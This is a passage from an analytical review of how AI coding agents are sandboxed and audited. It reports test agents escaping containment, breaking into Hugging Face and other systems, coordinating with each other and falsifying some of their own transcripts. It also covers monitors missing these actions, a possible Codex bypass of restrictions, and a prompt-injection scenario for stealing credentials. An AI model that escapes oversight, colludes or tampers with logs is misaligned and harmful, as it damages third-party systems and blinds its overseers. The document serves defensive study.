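Rashidi identifies another gap: every enforcement mechanism in the review depends on an honest policy writer and does nothing about mistakes in the policy. This is often a problem for coding agents, since a project's settings file can come from a stranger and a tired user can write a rule that is far too broad. The access control papers also neglect actions that are harmless in themselves but go beyond what the user asked for. One study in the review found these in up to 17.1% of cases under realistic prompts. This figure measures how often agents overstep, whereas the similar miss rate of Claude Code's classifier measures how often a check fails to stop them.

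Rashidi's conclusions depend on a small sample. Only four of the five isolation papers focus on confinement; the fifth is mainly about letting a person take over from an agent. Rashidi, the review's only author, assigned each paper to one category, so a paper that combines isolation with access control would appear under only one of them. Rashidi released the list of papers and categories so that others can dispute the choices. A reader who knows of a study that tests both defences together could fairly quickly show that the gap is smaller than it appears in the review.

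## Outside reviewers, auditors and regulators

Outside tests can't show how a developer configures its servers or how its staff respond when a limit fails. Only an "examined" claim can cover both. The AI Agent Index had found no outside examination of a sandbox by the end of 2025, and Pluto Security's later work on Anthropic's products relied on what a customer can reach. In mid-2026, a series of accidents gave OpenAI and Anthropic a strong reason to give outside researchers internal access.

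### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some agents got onto the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems during similar tests. AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

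All these agents were being tested in environments that the developers or their partners had built for the purpose, not in Codex, Claude Code or another product described so far. The testers had also switched off safeguards that customers normally get, to measure the models' full capabilities. The incidents are therefore not evidence of a flaw in, say, Codex's Windows sandbox. They are better evidence of how the companies choose settings, notice problems and decide when to stop an agent, which they also have to do for their products.

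### OpenAI's account of its test environment

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Each test ran in its own container, with separate controls on the network. The containers had no direct internet access, but many could reach internal services, such as one that supplied software packages. OpenAI now considers blocking direct access insufficient, because a shared service may have connections that the container lacks. The leak from Claude Cowork had a similar cause, because a permitted destination offered more than the designers intended.

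The report is most useful on what OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
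| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence linking the agents to the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

An internal team had also seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, which seems fair. The monitoring detected trouble twice before the break-in, and staff investigated both times, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents were communicating with each other. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

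As part of its fixes, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and another, independent set in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating or replacing the supporting services and preventing a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI lists all this under "Changes made" but describes much of it as still in progress, so readers can't tell which protections were working in August. The emergency measures of 20 July are clearer. OpenAI required virtual machines for everything in that environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections.

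OpenAI also argues that its customers are better protected than its test environment was, and gives three results:

- With ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test "can drop over 100x".
- Automatic review, which Codex uses for requests to leave the sandbox, would have flagged "a multitude" of the dangerous actions.
- A monitor that reads the models' reasoning, as OpenAI now runs it, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

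The first result is about what a model tends to do, so it doesn't show that any limit would hold. The second has no denominator, and an attack can succeed if the reviewer misses only a few important steps. The third assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, which they did not fully do in June. OpenAI has changed that part of its procedure too, and staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

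### What METR and Redwood were allowed to examine

OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The more independent check came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

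The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to request data from OpenAI's systems rather than retrieve it themselves.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions: which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. They agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. So the outsiders with the best access to a major containment failure examined the agents' behaviour but did not assess the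 containment, and OpenAI's account of its new defences is still only "stated".

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so Fortune's description is roughly accurate. The period excludes the first warning signs in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

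Within these limits, METR confirmed that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To check whether OpenAI had supplied the relevant records, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The sample leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, but even a rough check is much better than trusting the company's selection.

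On the first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted that this selection was a limitation, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR writes that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. The original plan was for two days, and a report written at that point would have depended much more on what OpenAI thought relevant.

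METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the review. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and some of those agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The agents under investigation had also made false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small experiments of this kind, but could not rule out more serious tampering. Companies that plan to rely on an agent's logs after an incident should probably store them where the agent cannot write.

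OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reports that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers affected some judgement calls during editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A reviewer who needs a company's goodwill for future investigations has a reason to soften its criticism.

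According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation should include checking whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably fix the root causes, and METR thought the investigation could take weeks or months.

### A pilot review that touched Codex

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August that did cover safeguards, namely the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that each organisation sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring and a potential way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

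That finding is probably the closest anyone has come to an "examined" claim about the containment of a coding agent that customers use, but it is of limited help to those customers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, so the fix is only "stated" even though the flaw is "examined".

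### Anthropic's single layer of defence

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, says less about the incidents than OpenAI's report but more about what testers should do differently. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic admits it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It should also have stated the limits in the prompts, verified that the sandbox was sealed, and had monitoring that could intervene.

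Anthropic says it paused its hacking tests while it made changes. By its account, a classifier now blocks an action if a model seems to be trying to escape from a test, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also says it moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and has its own models look for ways out. It reports that it searched the transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach something outside, but did find misconfigurations that models had used.

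Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It connects only to the model's API, and the access keys stay outside.
- Testers check the configuration before every test.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
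- Testers confirm that the task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task often look for other routes.
- Prompts phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as descriptions of the environment.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

Anthropic does not apply these requirements to ordinary customers, whose models have more safeguards. The requirements still contrast sharply with the open network default that Pluto Security found in Managed Agents.

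According to the post, Anthropic uses "sandboxing or auto-mode classifiers" for the most autonomous agents inside the company. The "or" suggests that some of these agents run with a classifier and no sandbox, which would go against the advice in Anthropic's containment article.

### The incident Anthropic found while preparing for METR

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and reported that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

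So the prospect of an outside review led to a finding before the review took place. The finding also strengthens a complaint that US Rep. Casar's office made in a letter to Anthropic. The office objected that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for roughly three months, and that Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

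Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating in their reasoning that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September Anthropic thought the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real too readily, and that it had trusted their written reasoning too much. Even an honest account from a developer may be wrong in the first weeks after an incident.

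In the assessment, Anthropic tested whether its product safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The test is easier to interpret than OpenAI's because Anthropic reported the misses. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the most serious incident because it relied on the model's conclusion that nothing real was at stake. This somewhat supports the design of auto mode, whose classifier never receives Claude's explanations. But the test covered only three incidents, and auto mode's classifier would have missed one of them.

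METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks. It may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its researchers. No report appears to have come out by late November 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

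Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right about this, because an evaluator that depends on its subject for income has a reason to avoid conclusions that would end the contract.

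METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, so it does not have that particular conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work under the new terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publicly object to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing what was redacted.

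Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

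The table compares four of the reviews inside the two companies.

| Review | People and time | Limits on publication | Is product containment in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Broad summary only, with no independent right to disclose redactions | Only through the finding about Codex |
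| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people, since October | No veto; redactions in set categories | Not named, though METR may report on safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Not named; it covers models that try to subvert controls |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it could also keep out useful information that an inside reviewer is well placed to hear, such as an engineer's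 remark that colleagues often switch a certain limit off. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can make the refusal public.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that its terms fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators don't have employee-level access. OpenAI's wording supports his argument, since the company offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Anthropic's terms are closer to what both chief executives promised.

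### How much redaction can remove

A company's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published report, as happened in a separate METR project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not containment. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators.

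*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. It was written under an older arrangement that gave Anthropic more power. Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, but it redacted nothing. The subject of a review may therefore be a better guide than the contract to what a company will redact. A company would have a respectable reason to redact much of a detailed report on a sandbox, since the details could help attackers.

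### Safety cases

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as a complement to its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Apollo will assess four claims that could form the outline of a safety case: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

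Those claims are mostly about the model. A safety case for containment would start from a claim about the environment, for example that a sandboxed command cannot reach any destination off the allowlist. It would then list what the claim depends on, including the proxy's rules, the services behind each permitted destination, and the people who can change either. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's test environment depended on an assumption that shared internal services offered no way out, and a reviewer who had seen that assumption listed could have challenged it. But if a company does not share the document, outsiders learn only that it exists.

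### The White House accord, the EU and the courts

OpenAI also links its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) accurately describes it as self-policing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since chosen their own evaluators and negotiated different terms with them. OpenAI says its commitment covers "independent assessments of our safety controls". That could include a product's sandbox, but the first assessments it has announced cover models in training and internal use.

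Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. A code of practice under the Act also provides for outside evaluators with "appropriate" access, which could mean anything from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals. But these duties apply to models, so they cover how a company confines a coding agent on a customer's laptop only indirectly, as part of how the company manages the risks of its most capable models. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, so it could learn a lot about a sandbox without telling customers.

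Outsiders can also obtain internal records through lawsuits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that he called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may contest these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could demand documents about containment that no voluntary reviewer was allowed to publish, though a court might keep some sealed.

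### What a certificate attests

Business customers are more likely to receive a certificate or an auditor's report than anything from METR. AI companies commonly offer SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and both can sound more relevant to containment than they are.

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year. The auditor examines the controls with inside access, but the company writes the description of the system and its controls. A report might therefore cover the company's reviews of who can log in to its servers but not whether an agent's container can reach the internet. Companies usually share the full report only under a confidentiality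 agreement.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate means that a certification body found suitable policies, responsibilities and risk assessments in place, but not that anyone tried to break out of a sandbox. Two companies could hold the certificate even if one runs its agent in a virtual machine and the other gives its agent the user's full rights.

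A customer can still learn something from these documents by reading the scope first. For a hosted agent, the customer can check whether the audited system includes the servers where the agent runs its commands, and whether the auditor tested the network rules there. For an agent on the customer's own computer, neither document is likely to help much, because the settings that matter are on a machine the auditor never saw.

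## How the disclosures compare

The developers' accounts are hard to compare because each company chose its own subjects. Anthropic wrote at length about failures, OpenAI about the difficulties of sandboxing on Windows, and GitHub mostly about the settings customers can change. The three tables below compare six products on the same twelve questions.

The letter after each answer shows the strongest evidence available to an outsider: S for stated, I for inspectable, T for testable and E for examined. "Not covered" means the developer's sandbox documentation omits the subject, although its other documents may address it. "None found" has the same meaning as in the AI Agent Index.

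### Twelve answers for each product

| Product and date of documentation (2026) | Where code runs | Mechanism | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, October | User's computer (T) | Seatbelt or Bubblewrap (I) | No (T) |
| Claude Cowork, October | Anthropic's servers, or the user's computer for some companies (T) | A sandbox for each cloud session (S); a VM on the desktop (T) | Yes (T) |
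| Codex (local), June and July | User's computer (T) | Seatbelt, Bubblewrap with seccomp, or OpenAI's Windows design (I) | Yes (T) |
| Gemini CLI, August | User's computer (T) | Seatbelt, containers, gVisor or Windows integrity labels (I) | No (I) |
| Cursor, November | User's computer (T) | Seatbelt, or Landlock with seccomp (S) | Yes, in the recommended mode (T) |
| Copilot cloud agent, August | GitHub's servers (T) | Temporary environment with a firewall (S) | Yes (T) |

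The next table shows what a sandboxed command can reach by default. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, it applies only after the user turns on the sandbox.

| Product | Can read | Can write | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Nearly the whole computer (T) | Project and temporary folders (T) | Closed until someone or something approves a site (T) | On the computer, and readable (T) |
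| Claude Cowork | Connected folders (T) | Connected folders (T) | Through a proxy; off for Enterprise customers (T) | Desktop version: in the computer's keychain, with a limited token in the VM (S) |
| Codex (local) | Most of the computer (T) | Workspace and temporary folders (T) | Off (T) | On the computer, and mostly readable (T) |
| Gemini CLI | On a Mac, most files; in a container, the project (I) | Project folder and a few others (I) | Open on a Mac (I) | Secrets in environment variables not hidden (I) |
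| Cursor | Nearly the whole computer (T) | Workspace and temporary folders (T) | Nearly 100 domains open (T) | On the computer, and readable (T) |
| Copilot cloud agent | The repository (T) | Its own branches (T) | GitHub's hosts and a recommended list (T) | Only secrets the customer gives it (T) |

The last five questions concern who controls the limits and what outsiders have learned about them.

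| Product | Who can grant exceptions | Logs for the customer | Public source code | Published failures | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | User, classifier or a saved rule (T) | Not covered | Sandbox runtime (I) | Several, with fixes (S) | Apollo Research attacked the classifier; Anthropic reported the results (S) |
| Claude Cowork | Nobody, for shell commands leaving the sandbox (S) | Event export; transcripts for Enterprise (T) | None found | Several, with fixes (S) | Only from outside, by Pluto Security (T) |
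| Codex (local) | User, or a reviewing agent if enabled (T) | Event export, off by default (T) | Harness and sandbox (I) | Failed sandbox tests and overly broad staff rules (I, S) | METR and Redwood found a possible bypass (E) |
| Gemini CLI | User, for one run (T) | Not covered | Yes (I) | Not covered | None found |
| Cursor | Classifier, then user (T) | Not covered | None found for the sandbox | Bugs confirmed in its forum (S) | None found |
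| Copilot cloud agent | Repository administrators, in advance (T) | Session logs and warnings about blocked requests (T) | None found | Known limits, but no failures (S) | None found |

Some of the answers for Copilot come from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* says that the agent receives only the secrets a customer adds to a separate "copilot" environment. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the agent's access to the repository as read-only, but the agent can also push to its own branches, so "read-only" seems to refer to everything except those branches. Microsoft says GitHub keeps the session logs for the life of the customer's account.

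An E appears only once, for a finding about Codex whose fix no outsider has verified. Users can test most of the other limits, especially on their own computers, but the value of a T depends on the test. For example, Cursor sets a variable inside the sandbox that names the mechanism in use. Reading this variable shows only what Cursor reports about itself, so trying something that the sandbox should block gives better evidence.

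### A limit that is on and a limit the user must find

For most people, the default matters more than anything else in the tables. An optional sandbox mainly protects users who know to look for it, and they are probably more careful than average. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both have usable sandboxes, but a new user of either product runs commands without one.

According to OpenAI, Codex recommends a default that gives the agent write access in folders under version control and read-only access in others. This is sensible because version control keeps earlier copies of the files, so a programmer can undo a bad edit, though it doesn't prevent leaks, which nobody can undo.

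Ordinary advice can also lead users to override a good default. In course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the sample Codex configuration turns network access on, with a comment that installations fail without it. The comment is true, and avoiding failed installations in class is an understandable reason to open the network. But unless students also turn on Codex's proxy, their sandboxed commands can then connect to anything. Any count of users with a sandbox on would still include these students, even though their sandboxes would lack the limit that best protects their credentials.

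### Wide read access leaves secrets to the network limit

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let a sandboxed command read most of the computer by default, so they depend almost entirely on limits on network access to protect secrets.

The limit on network access ranges from Codex's closed network to the nearly 100 domains that Cursor leaves open. Some entries in Cursor's list have a wildcard, which covers every address under a domain.

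Cursor's documentation for cloud agents tells customers to permit the exact storage address that the agents need rather than use a wildcard for every address in the same Amazon region, because the wildcard "creates an exfiltration path for a prompt-injected agent". Yet the default list for Cursor's local agent includes wildcards for Google's programming interfaces and for storage at the hosting companies Cloudflare and Vercel. Cursor may have good reasons, since package managers download from many such addresses. But the risk it describes applies to these wildcards too, and the local agent can read far more of the user's files than a cloud agent can.

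Copilot's agent avoids much of this problem because it runs on a machine that doesn't contain the programmer's other files. If a customer gives it no secrets, the only ones it can leak are those left in the code, though it can also leak the code itself. Cowork's cloud sandbox has a similar advantage until the user connects a folder that contains passwords.

### Exceptions granted by a user, a model or nobody

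In Codex, the user decides by default whether a command may cross the sandbox's boundary, and automatic review is optional. In Claude Code's auto mode and Cursor's recommended mode, a classifier decides first. These designs differ in how much they trust people or models, but the size of the exception being granted also matters when comparing them.

Under Claude Code's newer network rules, when auto mode runs with the sandbox on, Claude has to name the sites each command needs, and the classifier reviews the command and the sites together. Anthropic says approval opens those sites for that command only. A hijacked agent might still fool the classifier, but its access to those sites would end with the command, whereas a tired user in manual mode can approve a site that then stays open for months.

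Cursor lets users guide its classifier with instructions in plain English, such as a request to review every command that changes cloud resources. A project can include its own instructions, which Cursor combines with the user's. Instructions can tell the classifier to lean toward allowing an action, so a stranger's project could make it more permissive. Cursor's manual does not explain whether anything prevents this. A company can avoid the risk by setting instructions for the whole team, because Cursor then ignores user and project instructions.

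Nobody grants exceptions to the boundary during a task with Copilot's agent or Cowork's shell commands. This means a tired user or a misled classifier can't approve an unsafe exception, but the boundary still depends on an earlier decision about which sites and folders to include. If that decision was wrong, as it was when Cowork permitted all of Anthropic's API, there is no approval step during the task at which someone could notice the mistake.

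### A file that asks the agent to send a credential

Suppose a programmer downloads a stranger's project and asks an agent to fix a bug. One file contains hidden instructions to read a cloud access key from the programmer's home folder and send it to an outside server. In the worst case, the model follows them. The table compares Codex with Claude Code in that case, before and after the user turns on Claude Code's sandbox.

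| Step | Codex, default settings | Claude Code, default on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Claude Code, the same with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the key | Allowed | Allowed through the file reader | Allowed |
| Command connects to the server | Sandbox blocks it | Classifier should refuse the command | Proxy blocks it unless the classifier has approved the site |
| Agent asks for an exception | User decides | No exception needed | Classifier decides |

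In Codex, the published limit that should stop the leak is the network block. A user would need to check four things:

- No configuration file has turned network access on, as the university's sample does.
- No saved rule lets a general tool such as Python run outside the sandbox.
- On Windows, the stronger of the two sandbox modes is running.
- Connectors and MCP servers, which have separate controls, don't give the agent another way to send the key.

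The user can test the first point by using OpenAI's sandbox command to run a harmless program that contacts a website. The user should also run the program outside the sandbox. If it fails in both places, this shows only that the connection was down or the program was broken. On a Mac, Codex can also log what the sandbox denied, which helps identify the cause of a failure.

Even if the test passes, the agent can ask the user for network access and give an innocent-sounding reason, such as installing a missing package. The block ensures that someone has to review the request, but they may wrongly approve it.

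With default settings, Claude Code has no operating system limit that stops the leak. It relies on the classifier, which has a rule against sending secrets outside, and a user can't verify that the classifier would stop an attack they haven't seen. Turning on the sandbox adds the proxy, but in auto mode the same classifier decides which sites the proxy allows.

A stronger configuration makes the key unreadable. Blocking the file in the sandbox settings isn't enough, because that block doesn't cover Claude's own file reader. Once the key is in the model's context, Claude can include it in a later command or web request. A permission rule that denies reading the file is better because Anthropic applies such rules to both the file reader and the sandbox. The user can then test the setup by putting a dummy file in a blocked location and asking Claude to open it, first with the file reader and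 then with a sandboxed command.

In a post on the security settings of coding agents, the blogger Ju571nK (2026) cites a 2025 demonstration on Google's Antigravity. The agent's file reader would not open a file of secrets, and the model then read it with a shell command. A block on reading needs to cover every way the agent can reach the file.

### How default, hardened and enforced settings change the order

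Ju571nK argues that a single score for each product is misleading, and that readers should judge three configurations separately: the default, the strictest one a careful user can set up, and the one an administrator can enforce. The post doesn't rate any products. The table applies the post's categories to the stolen key, assuming the key is in the user's home folder and outside the project.

| Product | Default | Hardened by the user | Enforced by an administrator |
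|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Key readable; no sandbox | Key blocked, listed sites only, no retries outside the sandbox | Much of the same, but developers can still exempt commands |
| Claude Cowork | Key out of reach unless the user connects its folder | Fewer connected folders | Limits on which folders employees can connect |
| Codex (local) | Key readable; network off | Key blocked; network off | Only the permission profiles on a list |
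| Gemini CLI | Key readable; no sandbox | Key out of reach in a container | Not covered |
| Cursor | Key readable; nearly 100 domains open | Key blocked; the user's own list of sites | Limits on reading and sites that local files can't weaken |
| Copilot cloud agent | Key not on the machine | Recommended list turned off | Firewall on for every repository, with no local additions |

Codex has the strictest default of the four local products, but the difference is small once users tighten their settings. Claude Code also offers masking, which Codex's documentation does not describe. Masking helps when the agent needs to work with a real service, since blocking the key altogether would prevent that work.

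Hardened settings can fail without the user noticing. Codex users set stricter limits on reading through permission profiles, a newer system that OpenAI still labels as beta. If the older sandbox setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses that setting and ignores the profile. Someone could write a profile that blocks access to their keys and lose that protection because of a line they added a year earlier. OpenAI documents this behaviour, but a user who copied only its sample profile would have no reason to suspect it.

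The rules for combining settings matter just as much. In Claude Code, any source can block sandboxed commands from reading a credential, and no other source can remove the block. In Cursor, the project's setting for read access replaces the user's, according to Cursor. So a user might restrict the agent to the workspace and then open a project whose own file restores read access to the whole computer. Only a team administrator can set a read limit that a project can't loosen. Cursor is more cautious with network access, where it combines the lists of blocked sites from every source and denies unlisted sites if any source is set to do so.

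Administrators gain the most from Codex's profiles. When a company lists the profiles it permits, Codex rejects all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. The list also makes Codex use the profile system, which removes the problem with old settings. But requests to leave the sandbox have separate approval controls, so if an administrator restricts only the profiles, Codex can still leave the sandbox when a request is approved.

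In Claude Code, an administrator's locked list of sites does not apply to a tool that a developer has exempted from the sandbox. GitHub says that an enterprise sets baseline settings, which organisations can restrict further.

None of this helps someone who works alone, because they have no administrator. A freelance programmer who reads that a product supports locked network rules may be unable to buy that protection. Comparisons that mix the three configurations will tend to make products with many enterprise features look better than they are.

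### Whether publication helps attackers

A detailed account of a sandbox helps an attacker somewhat, because it can shorten the search for weaknesses. Anthropic's article explains that permitted destinations have been a weak point, and OpenAI's documentation explains which folders its Windows sandbox can't fully protect.

Agents also make it possible for a published attack to spread by itself, because an agent that reads the text of a prompt injection may follow it, whereas a description of an attack on ordinary software is harmless until a person turns it into a program. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, a chat service. Somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a unique marker to the discussion that would help them notice if an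 agent picked up the prompt.

The usual reply is that a sound design should not depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Likewise, a sandbox's network block should hold even against an attacker who has read its code. Attackers can also learn much of the design without the developer's help, since anyone can install a local agent and experiment with it. Even with Copilot's hosted agent, the security company StepSecurity recorded which programs the agent started during a task and which servers they contacted.

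I find the reply convincing for fixed limits.

A rule that blocks every connection works just as well when attackers know about it, but a classifier becomes less effective when attackers know its policy, because they can rehearse requests against it until one gets through. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, which may help attackers phrase their requests.

Publishing sandbox designs also helps other developers. Anthropic warns them to resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, before checking whether a path is permitted. Otherwise, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. The warning probably helps a small company building its first sandbox more than it helps experienced attackers, who have known this trick for decades.

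Secrecy is most justified for flaws that have no fix and for the exact text of working attacks. Developers can withhold both and still publish their designs, defaults and past failures. Anthropic's article takes roughly this approach, describing the malicious prompt's instructions without reproducing the prompt.

### Whether the developers disclosed selectively

The 2026 disclosures include more about safety than the reporting Staufer and colleagues called selective, but each developer still chose what to count.

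Anthropic admitted the most. Its article has four sections headed "Risk we missed". Three of the cases they describe (the startup flaws, the Cowork leak and the monitoring gap) began with someone outside the company, so outsiders could have described them anyway. Its account of the employee who ran the malicious prompt is better evidence of openness, because the exercise was internal and nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about it.

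In its manual, Anthropic also mentions smaller weaknesses without calling them failures. According to one note, before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address a permitted name resolved to, even one on the user's own machine. Readers cannot tell from the note whether anyone exploited this gap.

OpenAI made its main admissions in its code repository and a research paper, not in its articles for customers. It is open about some technical limits in its manual. For example, it warns that Codex's check for domain names that resolve to private addresses is "best-effort", and tells customers who face hostile name servers to add controls elsewhere.

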